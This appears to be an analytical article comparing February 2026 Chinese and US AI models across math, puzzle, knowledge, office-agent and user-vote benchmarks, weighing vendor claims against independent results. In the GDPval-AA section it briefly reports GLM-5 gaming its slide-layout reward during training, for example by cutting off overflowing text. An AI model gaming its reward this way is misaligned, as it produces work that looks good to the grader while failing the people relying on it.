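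The 2026 problems for the AIME mathematics competition appeared in February, after Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.5, so neither K2.5 nor Claude Opus 4.5 could have memorised them in training. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I* lists K2.5 at 92.5% on the first of that year's two papers, close to Claude's 93.3%. It lists GLM-5 at 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 90.6%.

These are probably Z.ai's own measurements. The scores on Wizwand's companion page, *Reasoning & General on HLE*, match Z.ai's published figures for Humanity's Last Exam to the decimal, so they aren't an outside check either.

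The bigger problem is that AIME has become too easy. Each exam has 15 problems worth 6.7 points each, and the six models on Wizwand's list are within 2.7 points of each other, less than the value of one problem. Z.ai's older GLM-4.7 is slightly ahead of GLM-5. Artificial Analysis dropped AIME 2025 from its combined index in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored near 97%, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

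Scores on GPQA Diamond are nearly as close together. The test has 198 graduate-level science questions, on which experts with doctorates average 65%. At a score of 88%, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 198), or 2.3 points, so the vendor scores of GLM-5, K2.5 and Seed2.0 Pro are statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus 4.5's.

The models' scores differ more on a harder competition. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes a test by the platform MathArena that uses 33 problems from the February 2026 round of HMMT, a US student tournament, excluding those that required proofs. In a table of published scores reposted by AlphaNeural, GLM-5.1, the successor to GLM-5, has 82.6% on this set, compared with 95.3% on AIME 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have 96.7% on the HMMT set. Their 14-point lead over GLM-5.1 equals nearly five problems, and the standard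 error of GLM-5.1's score is 6.6 points. The scores don't divide neatly by country, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 98.2% on AIME to 87.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the highest HMMT score, at 97.1%.

### ARC-AGI-2 and its hidden puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape, or to move each object until it touches a wall. The model has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and return the exact result. The puzzles need hardly any factual knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 2 to 10 members of the public without special training attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it.

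The nonprofit ARC Prize publishes some of the puzzles and withholds others. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 120 tasks and requires the companies that serve the models not to keep the data. Some leakage is still possible because the tasks pass through outside computers. Models cannot use web search, code execution or agent software. ARC Prize runs each model once on the whole set. For leaderboard scores, a task counts as solved if either of two answers is right.

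| Model | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (high) | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 52.9 | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (64,000 thinking tokens) | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 17.6 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | $0.28 |
| GLM-5 | 5 | $0.27 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 5 | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | $0.12 |

The OpenAI results come from *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, and Claude's come from ARC Prize's review of 2025. Blockchain.News' *ARC-AGI-2 Results* (2026) reports the Chinese models' results, which ARC Prize had posted on X by 2 March. ARC Prize noted that all four Chinese models scored below the leading labs' models from July 2025.

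The gap is too large to be due to chance. With 120 tasks, the standard error is about 4.6 points for GPT-5.2, 3 for K2.5 and 2 for GLM-5. Even K2.5's seven-point lead over GLM-5, about eight tasks, is probably real. Z.ai's claim that GLM-5 is comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 doesn't hold on this test, and neither would a similar claim for K2.5 or M2.5.

ByteDance's own *Seed2.0 Model Card* gives Seed2.0 Pro 37.5%, the same as Claude's official result and three times K2.5's. But ByteDance can't have downloaded the semi-private tasks, so if it ran the test itself, it must have used public ones, which may be in a model's training data. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* cites the AI company Poetiq, which found that many models do much worse on semi-private ARC tasks than on public ones. Poetiq thought ARC-AGI-2 was less affected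 than the first version.

ByteDance's scores for its rivals also differ from the official ones. It lists GPT-5.2 at 57.5% with high effort, above the 52.9% that ARC Prize measured at the stronger xhigh setting. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 29.1%, below the official 37.6%. If Seed2.0 Pro's score is off by a similar amount, its official result could range from the high twenties to the mid-forties. That would still put it far ahead of the other Chinese models and behind GPT-5.2.

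### Why the scores fell so far

Memorisation of old test questions does not explain the mathematics results well, since K2.5 held its level on AIME problems that became public only after its release. In ByteDance's table, Seed2.0 Pro fell from 98.3% on AIME 2025 to 94.2% on AIME 2026, or about one problem in 30, while GPT-5.2 fell by about half a problem. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), who run MathArena from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, report the same pattern in *Beyond Benchmarks*. In their newer tests, a model's scores on questions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent.

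Contamination may even favour the leaders on ARC. Models receive ARC grids as numbers, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, mentions models that used the correct colours without being told which number stood for each. They had presumably trained on ARC puzzles. That wouldn't give them the hidden answers, but practice with the format should help. OpenAI's ARC score rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 52.9% with GPT-5.2, while its AIME 2025 score rose only from 96% to 99%. This uneven improvement suggests that OpenAI changed something that particularly helps with this sort of puzzle, whether by training on similar ones or by getting more from long reasoning.

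Training concentrated on mathematics and code better explains the Chinese scores. ByteDance's own results, which cover large and small models from both countries, support this explanation.

| Model, ByteDance's figures (%) | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 99.0 | 57.5 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 98.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 31.1 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 93.0 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.3 | 29.1 |
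| GPT-5 mini (high) | 90.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 13.6 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 87.0 | 2.3 |

Like GLM-5, GPT-5 mini does well at competition mathematics but solves almost none of the ARC puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores close to K2.5 on ARC. Cheaper US models therefore show the same weakness, and a developer can apparently train a model to score near the top of AIME without making it much better at unfamiliar puzzles. Size may matter too, but the US companies don't disclose how large their models are.

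**Thinking time.** The Chinese models cost far less per task, possibly because they reasoned less. Token prices allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5 costs $25 per million output tokens, so its $2.20 per task covers at most 88,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 costs $14 per million, which gives at most 136,000. Several outside hosts charged about $3.20 per million for GLM-5, so its $0.27 per task covers about 84,000. GLM-5 seems to have written about as much as Claude but solved about a seventh as many puzzles. Shorter reasoning might therefore explain part of GPT-5.2's lead but hardly any of Claude's. These estimates ignore input costs, which are small here, and ARC Prize may have paid a different price for GLM-5.

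Faults in serving can distort open models' scores. Dekoninck and colleagues found that prompts, tool limits and failed API calls can change scores substantially, and they try to reproduce a developer's own result before publishing theirs. Outside hosts served GLM-5 at half its original numerical precision. ARC Prize uses an outside host only when the developer offers no API, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that unanswered puzzles count as wrong. But lost answers could turn a true score of 50% into 5% only if nine out of ten correct answers disappeared, and this would have to happen to models from four companies.

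The size of the gap in points can be misleading. K2.5 was less than six points behind OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.1, which was only three months old in February and had scored 17.6%. One round of training had raised OpenAI's score by 35 points.

### Research-level physics and mathematics

CritPt's problems are closer to scientific work. Zhu, Tian and colleagues introduced the test in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), where the top score was 4.0%, by GPT-5 without tools. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 problems, each modelled on a small research project that a beginning researcher might get. According to Epoch AI, the problems are unpublished, experts spent an average of over 40 hours reviewing each one, and the answers are formulas, lists of numbers or short programs that are hard to guess. Artificial Analysis runs 70 of the problems, without agent software.

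In January 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 11.6%, or about eight problems, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 9.1% (about six) and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6% (about three). AlphaNeural lists GLM-5.1 at 4.6%, and GLM-5 is unlikely to have done much better than its successor. Z.ai could fairly call its model comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on this test, since both solved very few problems. GLM-5.1 trails GPT-5.2 by seven points, or about five problems. If the two models had opposite results on nine problems, the standard error of the difference would be √9 / 70, or 4.3 points, so the gap is probably, but not certainly, real.

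The same table shows that GPQA Diamond, a familiar science test, can miss large differences between models. MiniMax M3, the successor to M2.5, scores 93% on it and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 93.6%, but on CritPt M3 scores 3.7% and Claude 20.9%.

Other Chinese developers improved quickly on CritPt, which tests research physics. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 20.9%, level with Opus 4.8 and much higher than the previous version, GLM-5.1. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 23.4% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 20.0%. All three were well above GPT-5.2's score at the start of the year but below GPT-5.5's 27.1%.

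FrontierMath is the best-known test of advanced mathematics with unpublished problems. It has 350 original problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and the 50 hardest in Tier 4, according to Our World in Data. A score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and a score of 20% on Tier 4 has a standard error of 5.7 points. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later audited it and corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. A score from February 2026 therefore can't be compared directly with one on the corrected version, though the order of the models should mostly hold.

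MathArena has since retired its competitions because they had become too easy and too exposed, and it now writes questions from new research papers. Its final-answer questions rank models much as FrontierMath does, with a correlation of 0.95 across 28 models tested on both MathArena's questions and FrontierMath's Tier 4. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has an expected score of 54.3%, compared with 80.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro is four to six months behind the frontier.

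One MathArena test asks models to prove false statements. A model earns three points for recognising that the statement is false, two for admitting that it has no proof, and none for a bogus proof. A model that always admitted that it had no proof would score 66.7%. No open model beats that score, and neither does Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

### Knowledge, guessing and the claim about GLM-5

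In February some press coverage credited GLM-5 with a lead over every US model in reliable knowledge. The claim rests on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains that ordinary accuracy scores encourage guessing, since a wrong answer costs nothing. This test takes away a point for each wrong answer, gives one for each right answer, and leaves the score alone when a model declines. With a for the share answered correctly and w for the share answered wrongly,

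index = 100 × (a − w)

A model that declines every question gets 0, and a guess pays only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct:

hallucination rate = w / (1 − a)

The figures in the next table are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* as of early March 2026. "Declined" includes a few partial answers.

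| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Index | Right when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 33 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 16 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.7 | 32.5 | 21.8 | 13 | 58 |
| GLM-5 | 26.9 | 24.9 | 48.3 | 2 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 43.8 | 44.8 | 11.4 | −1 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.3 | 42.4 | 23.3 | −8 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 31.4 | 61.1 | 7.5 | −30 | 34 |
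| GLM-4.7 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 6.9 | −35 | 31 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 26.2 | 65.9 | 7.9 | −40 | 28 |

At launch, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* review gave the model a score of −1, up from −36 for GLM-4.7. GLM-5's score later rose to 2. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also gained three points between January and March, which suggests that Artificial Analysis had revised the questions or the marking, not that GLM-5 had improved.

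GLM-5's answers show no gain in factual knowledge over its predecessor, GLM-4.7. It got 144 fewer questions right and 2,340 fewer wrong. Declining more often would by itself have raised the index. If GLM-4.7 had declined questions at random until it answered as few as GLM-5 did, about 16% of its responses would have been right and 35% wrong, for an index of −19. GLM-5 scored 21 points higher than that, so it must be better than chance at declining questions it would have got wrong, which is a real gain for users.

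The press claim that GLM-5 is ahead of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in knowledge reliability is still wrong. The claim, repeated in eci-usa's repost *z.ai's open source GLM-5 achieves record low hallucination rate* (2026), is based on GLM-5's index of −1, which is slightly worse than a model would get by answering nothing. In January, Gemini 3 Pro already had an index of 13 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 10.

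The claim confuses the index with the hallucination rate, where GLM-5's 34% was much lower than Claude's 60%, GPT-5.2's 80% and Gemini 3 Pro's 91%. Artificial Analysis called it the lowest of the models tested, but several older models have lower rates in the March table, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 at 26%. Google's tiny Gemma 3 270M has a rate of 32%, though it answers less than 1% of the questions correctly. A model can therefore get a low rate by declining to answer, even if it can answer almost no questions correctly.

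The last column shows how often each model was right when it gave an answer. GLM-5 was right 52% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2 and less often than Claude or Gemini. It roughly matched GPT-5.2 on reliability but not on knowledge, because it answered 27% of all questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2.

In the vendor tables, K2.5 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same score on SimpleQA Verified, but on the outside test, AA-Omniscience, K2.5's accuracy was 34.3%, 9.5 points behind GPT-5.2. The test has 6,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is only about 0.6 points. Reasoning effort explains part of the gap, because GPT-5.2 scored 37.7% at medium effort, which cut its lead to 3.4 points. K2.5 scored only 22.9% with thinking switched off, so longer reasoning evidently helps a model recall facts as well as solve problems.

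ByteDance argues in its model card that SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam often reward rare facts that are only occasionally useful at work. This objection is reasonable for a company whose customers mostly give the model documents to work from. ByteDance offers two tests of professional knowledge instead. On LPFQA, built from questions in expert forums, Seed2.0 Pro scores 52.6%, level with Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.8 points behind GPT-5.2. On Encyclo-K, drawn from books, it leads with 65.7% to Gemini's 64.9%. But ByteDance designed and ran both tests itself, and it concedes in the card that Gemini's advantage in rarely mentioned facts is closely related to user experience.

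## Outside tests of agents doing office, business and computer work

GLM-5's best independent results are in office and business work. It matched Claude Opus 4.5 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of office tasks, and finished about $500 behind it in a simulated year running a vending machine business. The other Chinese models did less well, and three prominent agent tests have no results for any of the February releases.

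### Office work compared in pairs

GDPval-AA's 220 tasks come from GDPval, a dataset OpenAI built with professionals from 44 occupations. In one task, the model acts as an electronics shop supervisor and has to make a daily task list that staff can initial as they finish each job. Other tasks require spreadsheets, slides or diagrams. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, every model works in the same open-source harness, Stirrup, which lets it run commands and browse the web.

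In February, another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared two models' anonymous outputs for the same task and scored the result as a win, a loss or a tie. Artificial Analysis converted these results into Elo ratings. Agents could take up to 100 turns per task, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

| Model | Rating, 6 March 2026 | Margin | Expected win rate against Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
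| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1606 | −36 / +42 | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 1462 | −32 / +36 | 59% |
| GLM-5 | 1413 | −28 / +32 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1400 | −25 / +34 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1289 | −32 / +34 | 35% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1212 | −29 / +30 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1212 | −29 / +29 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1201 | −34 / +30 | 24% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 1085 | −32 / +33 | 14% |

All of these models had reasoning switched on. The ratings had barely changed since mid-February. Z.ai's report *GLM-5* lists the ratings from 15 February, when GLM-5 had 1409 and Kimi K2.5 had 1288. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same ratings then as in March. Seed2.0 isn't on the leaderboard.

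The 13-point gap between GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is well inside the margins of error, so the two models are tied. This supports Z.ai's parity claim better than its own tables do, because Z.ai had no part in the testing. GPT-5.2 leads GLM-5 by 49 points and should win about 57% of their contests. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin on the difference is √(32² + 32²), or about 45 points, so the lead is probably real but small. The lead also depends on the effort setting, since GPT-5.2 scored 1417 at medium effort, practically the same as GLM-5.

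Claude Opus 4.6 is 193 points above GLM-5, which corresponds to winning three contests out of four. Z.ai gained 206 points between GLM-4.7 (1207) and GLM-5 (1413), enough to catch up with Opus 4.5. In the same month, Anthropic also gained 206 points by moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro for bias towards its own work, and the ratings show little sign of it, since Gemini 3 Pro came 31st, just below MiniMax M2.5. A preference for good-looking documents is harder to rule out. Z.ai trained GLM-5 to make slides and rewarded it for spacing, layout and the appearance of the finished page. Early in that training, the model raised its score with tricks such as cutting off text that didn't fit, and Z.ai had to close the loopholes. GLM-5 doesn't accept images, so it can't view the slides it makes. The training should help it when a judge compares two slide decks,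 but it should also help customers, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

The scores also depend on Stirrup. Artificial Analysis ran the same tasks in some consumer chat apps, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1319 in Anthropic's own app, 81 points lower than in Stirrup. It tied with GLM-5 when both models ran in Stirrup, but the two may not tie in consumer apps.

Some coverage presents these ratings as percentages, which are easily mistaken for shares of tasks completed. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives GLM-5 45% on GDPval-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57%. These figures fit the formula (rating − 500) / 2000, which turns GLM-5's rating of 1409 into 45% and Sonnet's 1633 into 57%. Artificial Analysis uses the same formula for a newer office test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

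The February ratings can't be compared with current ones either, because Artificial Analysis reset the scale in June 2026 and later replaced the single judge with a panel.

### The rest of the Chinese field on the same tasks

None of the other Chinese models matched Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Kimi K2.5 came closest, but it would lose about 65% of its contests with Opus 4.5 and 73% with GPT-5.2. Moonshot claimed parity in software engineering, so these results don't refute its claim, but they show that the model's standing in coding doesn't carry over to office work.

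The Chinese models do much better against Gemini 3 Pro. K2.5 should beat it 62% of the time, and M2.5 and Qwen3.5 are tied with it, so Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.5 is comparable to Gemini 3 Pro holds on this test. Qwen3.5 scored slightly higher with reasoning switched off, at 1255, but the margins of error of its two ratings overlap.

MiniMax reported a 59% win rate for M2.5 against peer models on its own office benchmark, which corresponds to a lead of 63 Elo points. M2.5 scored 1212 on GDPval-AA, so peers that far behind it would score about 1149, lower than GLM-5, K2.5 or any of the three US flagships. The 59% may be accurate for MiniMax's benchmark, but it doesn't show that M2.5 beats the leading models at office work.

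Only GLM-5 reached the leaders, but other models also improved on their predecessors. K2.5 gained 275 points over Kimi K2 Thinking, more than GLM-5 gained over its predecessor, and M2.5 gained 122 over M2.1. But neither K2.5 nor GLM-5 clearly improved on its predecessor on SWE-rebench's January bug fixes. The developers' models seem to have improved more that winter at producing documents with tools than at repairing unfamiliar code.

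The value of a high rating to an employer is less certain. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole job. Elo ratings also compare models only with each other, so two models can tie whether their documents are both good enough to send to a client or both need redoing.

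### A simulated year in the vending business

Vending-Bench 2 puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and pays daily fees, and its score is the money left at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added problems that real businesses face, such as dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes many millions of tokens, far more than any of these models can hold in its context.

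| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 |
| GLM-5 | $4,432 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | $3,591 |
| GLM-4.7 | $2,377 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $1,198 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $1,034 |

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, carried out the runs independently, and Z.ai included the figures in its report. Each balance is the average of five runs.

Five runs are few for a simulation in which one bad order early in the year can reduce the money available for every later one. Z.ai's table doesn't show how much the runs varied, but it's possible to calculate how much variation would make each gap unreliable. If the balances of single runs have a standard deviation s, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of s × √(2/5), or about 0.63s. GLM-5's $535 deficit to Claude Opus 4.5 is at least two standard errors only if s is no more than about $420,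 less than a tenth of either balance. For its $841 lead over GPT-5.2, the limit is about $670. Runs of a year-long business could easily vary by more than that, so the order of these three models is uncertain. GLM-5's lead over K2.5 is much more certain, since s would have to exceed $2,500, twice K2.5's whole balance, before the gap fell below two standard errors.

Z.ai says that GLM-5 "approaches Claude Opus 4.5" on this test, which is a fair description. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 was again far ahead, at $8,018, or 81% more than GLM-5, according to the Hugging Face model card for GLM-5.1. The card lists GLM-5.1 at $5,634.

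On the same card, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with $911, about a sixth of what the older Gemini 3 Pro had earned, even though it was the stronger model on most other tests. A low balance can therefore come from a specific weakness in this simulation rather than from being a poor agent in general. That may also explain why Kimi K2.5 finished with only $1,198 despite its respectable rating for office work. Its low balance is still a concern for a buyer who wants a model to run something unattended for months.

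### Customer service and tool use

In τ²-Bench, an agent handles customer service conversations with a second AI model that plays the customer. The customer can also take actions. In the telecom part, for example, the agent may have to guide the customer through repairing a phone connection. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that GLM-5 scored 98% on this part with reasoning and 97% without. Artificial Analysis probably measured these scores itself, because its index includes the telecom part and it tests GLM-5 in both modes.

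Another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking from January, had the highest score, 98.2%, so GLM-5 was not the only Chinese model at the top on this test. But scores this high leave almost no room for a better model to stand out, so the result is weak evidence of parity.

Z.ai's report has scores for the wider benchmark, which includes retail and airline customers. GLM-5 scored 89.7%, behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 91.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 90.7%, and ahead of GPT-5.2 at 85.5% and Kimi K2.5 at 80.2%. These are vendor scores, and the set-up may have raised GLM-5's score. Z.ai noticed that the simulated customers sometimes made the agent fail by ending the conversation too early, so it rewrote their instructions for retail and telecom.

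The repair was reasonable, but some of the new instructions go beyond it. They tell the retail customer to check that the agent has completed every request before hanging up, and to stay if the result is wrong, which gives the agent another chance to correct a mistake. Z.ai reran the rivals on MCP-Atlas but doesn't say that it did so on τ²-Bench. If the rivals' scores come from the original instructions, GLM-5's four-point lead over GPT-5.2 may be partly due to easier customers.

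GLM-5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index and ranked third overall at its release, according to the company's *GLM-5* review. The index adds little to the results above, because Artificial Analysis attributes the score mainly to GDPval-AA. An average that counts GLM-5's rescaled GDPval-AA rating (45.6) twice and its telecom score (98) once also comes to about 63. If the index is calculated this way, GLM-5's third place largely repeats its GDPval-AA rank, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

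The next table compares the five models that have results on all of the agent tests. It adds Tool-Decathlon, which tests long jobs that require many different software tools. The last two rows are from Z.ai's table.

| Test | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (rating) | 1413 | 1400 | 1462 | 1201 | 1289 |
| Vending-Bench 2 (balance) | $4,432 | $4,967 | $3,591 | $5,478 | $1,198 |
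| τ²-Bench | 89.7% | 91.6% | 85.5% | 90.7% | 80.2% |
| Tool-Decathlon | 39.2% | 43.5% | 46.3% | 36.4% | 27.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on the vending business test and last on the office work test. GPT-5.2 leads on GDPval-AA and Tool-Decathlon but comes fourth on the other two tests. Because the rankings vary this much between tests, a developer can nearly always find an agent test on which its model beats some US flagship. Z.ai's claim that its model is better than Gemini 3 Pro holds on some of these tests but not others.

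GLM-5 is second or third on all four tests. Its rank varies less than that of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, so "comparable" to the US models describes it better here than on the puzzles or the factual questions. Kimi K2.5 is last on three of the tests and second to last on the fourth. It trails by an especially wide margin on Tool-Decathlon, where it scored more than 11 points below GLM-5 and 18 below GPT-5.2.

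### Three tests without the new Chinese models

The recruitment company Mercor built a harder test of professional work and published it in January 2026. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days acting out client projects and left behind all the emails, spreadsheets and documents they produced. An agent gets access to one of these 33 project archives, which average 166 files, and has to complete a task in it. One of the shorter tasks is to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from one file and the earnings from another. Professionals estimated that the 480 tasks would take them an average of 1.8 hours each.

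Each task has up to ten criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. Gemini 3 Flash marks the work, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of the 747 marks they had also given. GDPval-AA's judge cannot be checked as strongly, because it is harder to decide which of two reports is better than whether a number is correct.

Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times per task. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%, a difference that isn't statistically significant, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 18.4%. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge. In a sample of its own work, it wrongly passed only one of 84 criteria, about the same rate as for the other models. On GDPval-AA, Gemini 3 Flash was 271 points below GPT-5.2, so the order of the US models also differs between the two tests.

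The test included no models from the February wave. The only Chinese entry was the older Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 4.0%. Given eight attempts at each task, it solved 14.4% of the tasks at least once but only 0.3% every time. It averaged 92 steps and 1.6 million tokens per task, so short runs don't explain the low score. K2.5 gained 275 points over K2 Thinking on GDPval-AA, so K2 Thinking's results are a poor guide to how K2.5 would do here, and an even poorer guide to how GLM-5 would.

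Alibaba's later Qwen4 Max now leads a version of this test run by Artificial Analysis, which uses 452 of the tasks. It scored 59.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 47.1%. Mercor has published the tasks, marking criteria and model answers, so part of any later score could come from a model having trained on them.

The **Remote Labor Index** consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid for, including 3D models, videos, architectural plans and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, trained human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The published score is the share of projects that pass.

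Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.17% of projects, Claude Opus 4.5 3.75%, GPT-5.2 2.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 1.25%. Scale AI's table contains none of the new Chinese models. Including them would have shown little at the time because scores were so low. Opus 4.5's 3.75% is only nine projects, with a standard error of 1.2 points, and a model that failed every project would have been less than four points behind it. The test has become more useful as models have improved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in July 2026, nearly four times the best score in February.

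**METR's time horizons.** METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the model takes. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

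Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for the US models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6, the newest US model, has twice GPT-5.2's time horizon at a 50% chance of success, which is the headline measure, but almost the same horizon at 80%. It was therefore a smaller advance for work that has to be right most of the time.

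METR's log of updates, which runs to May 2026, includes no model from the February wave. Its last Chinese entry is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes models that matter for assessing the risks of autonomous AI. Open models also take extra work, because METR first has to find a host that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks. Even if METR had tested GLM-5, the wide intervals would have made it hard to tell whether it matched Claude Opus 4.5. Any time horizon between about three and ten hours would have been compatible with Opus 4.5's.

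## Votes by users in blind comparisons

On Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In February 2026, GLM-5 had the highest rating there of any open-weights model for both text and coding. In text, it rated slightly below Claude Opus 4.5 and further below Gemini 3 Pro, both of which Z.ai called GLM-5's equals.

### From votes to ratings

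An Arena user types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for one answer, or marks the two as tied or both bad, and then sees the models' names. By February, users had cast more than 5.3 million votes on 316 models, according to AI Directory. The site had changed its name on 28 January, as MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) notes.

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings whose predicted win rates best match all the votes together, instead of updating ratings after every game as chess does. The Elo formula still converts the gap between two ratings into an expected win rate.

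A rating needs thousands of votes to be precise. If two models are evenly matched, the share of n votes that one of them wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near that point, one rating point changes the expected win rate by ln(10)/1600, or about 0.14 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second and allowing two standard errors either way gives roughly

95% margin = 680 / √n

The margin of error is about 6 points with 12,000 votes and 15 points with 2,000. Arena says it has always published these margins and shown which models are tied within them.

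Arena also removes some votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which cuts about 10% of votes. It drops conversations in which the user tries to learn a model's name (under 4%) and users whose voting looks statistically abnormal. These filters make it harder for a company's supporters to vote for its model.

Voters may also favour an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, therefore added answer length and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists to the model. In simplified form,

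log-odds that A beats B = c × (rating of A − rating of B) + s × (style of A − style of B)

Here c is ln(10)/400, and s is estimated from the votes. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, s accounts for that advantage, so the ratings exclude it. Arena publishes corrected ratings for its text and vision boards but not for its code board.

### GLM-5 against Claude and Gemini on text

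The last column of the table applies the Elo formula to GLM-5's launch-day rating of 1452.

| Model, text board | Rating | When (2026) | GLM-5's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 1502 | about March | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1489 | before 6 February | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 1468 | before 6 February | 48% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1454 | February | 50% |
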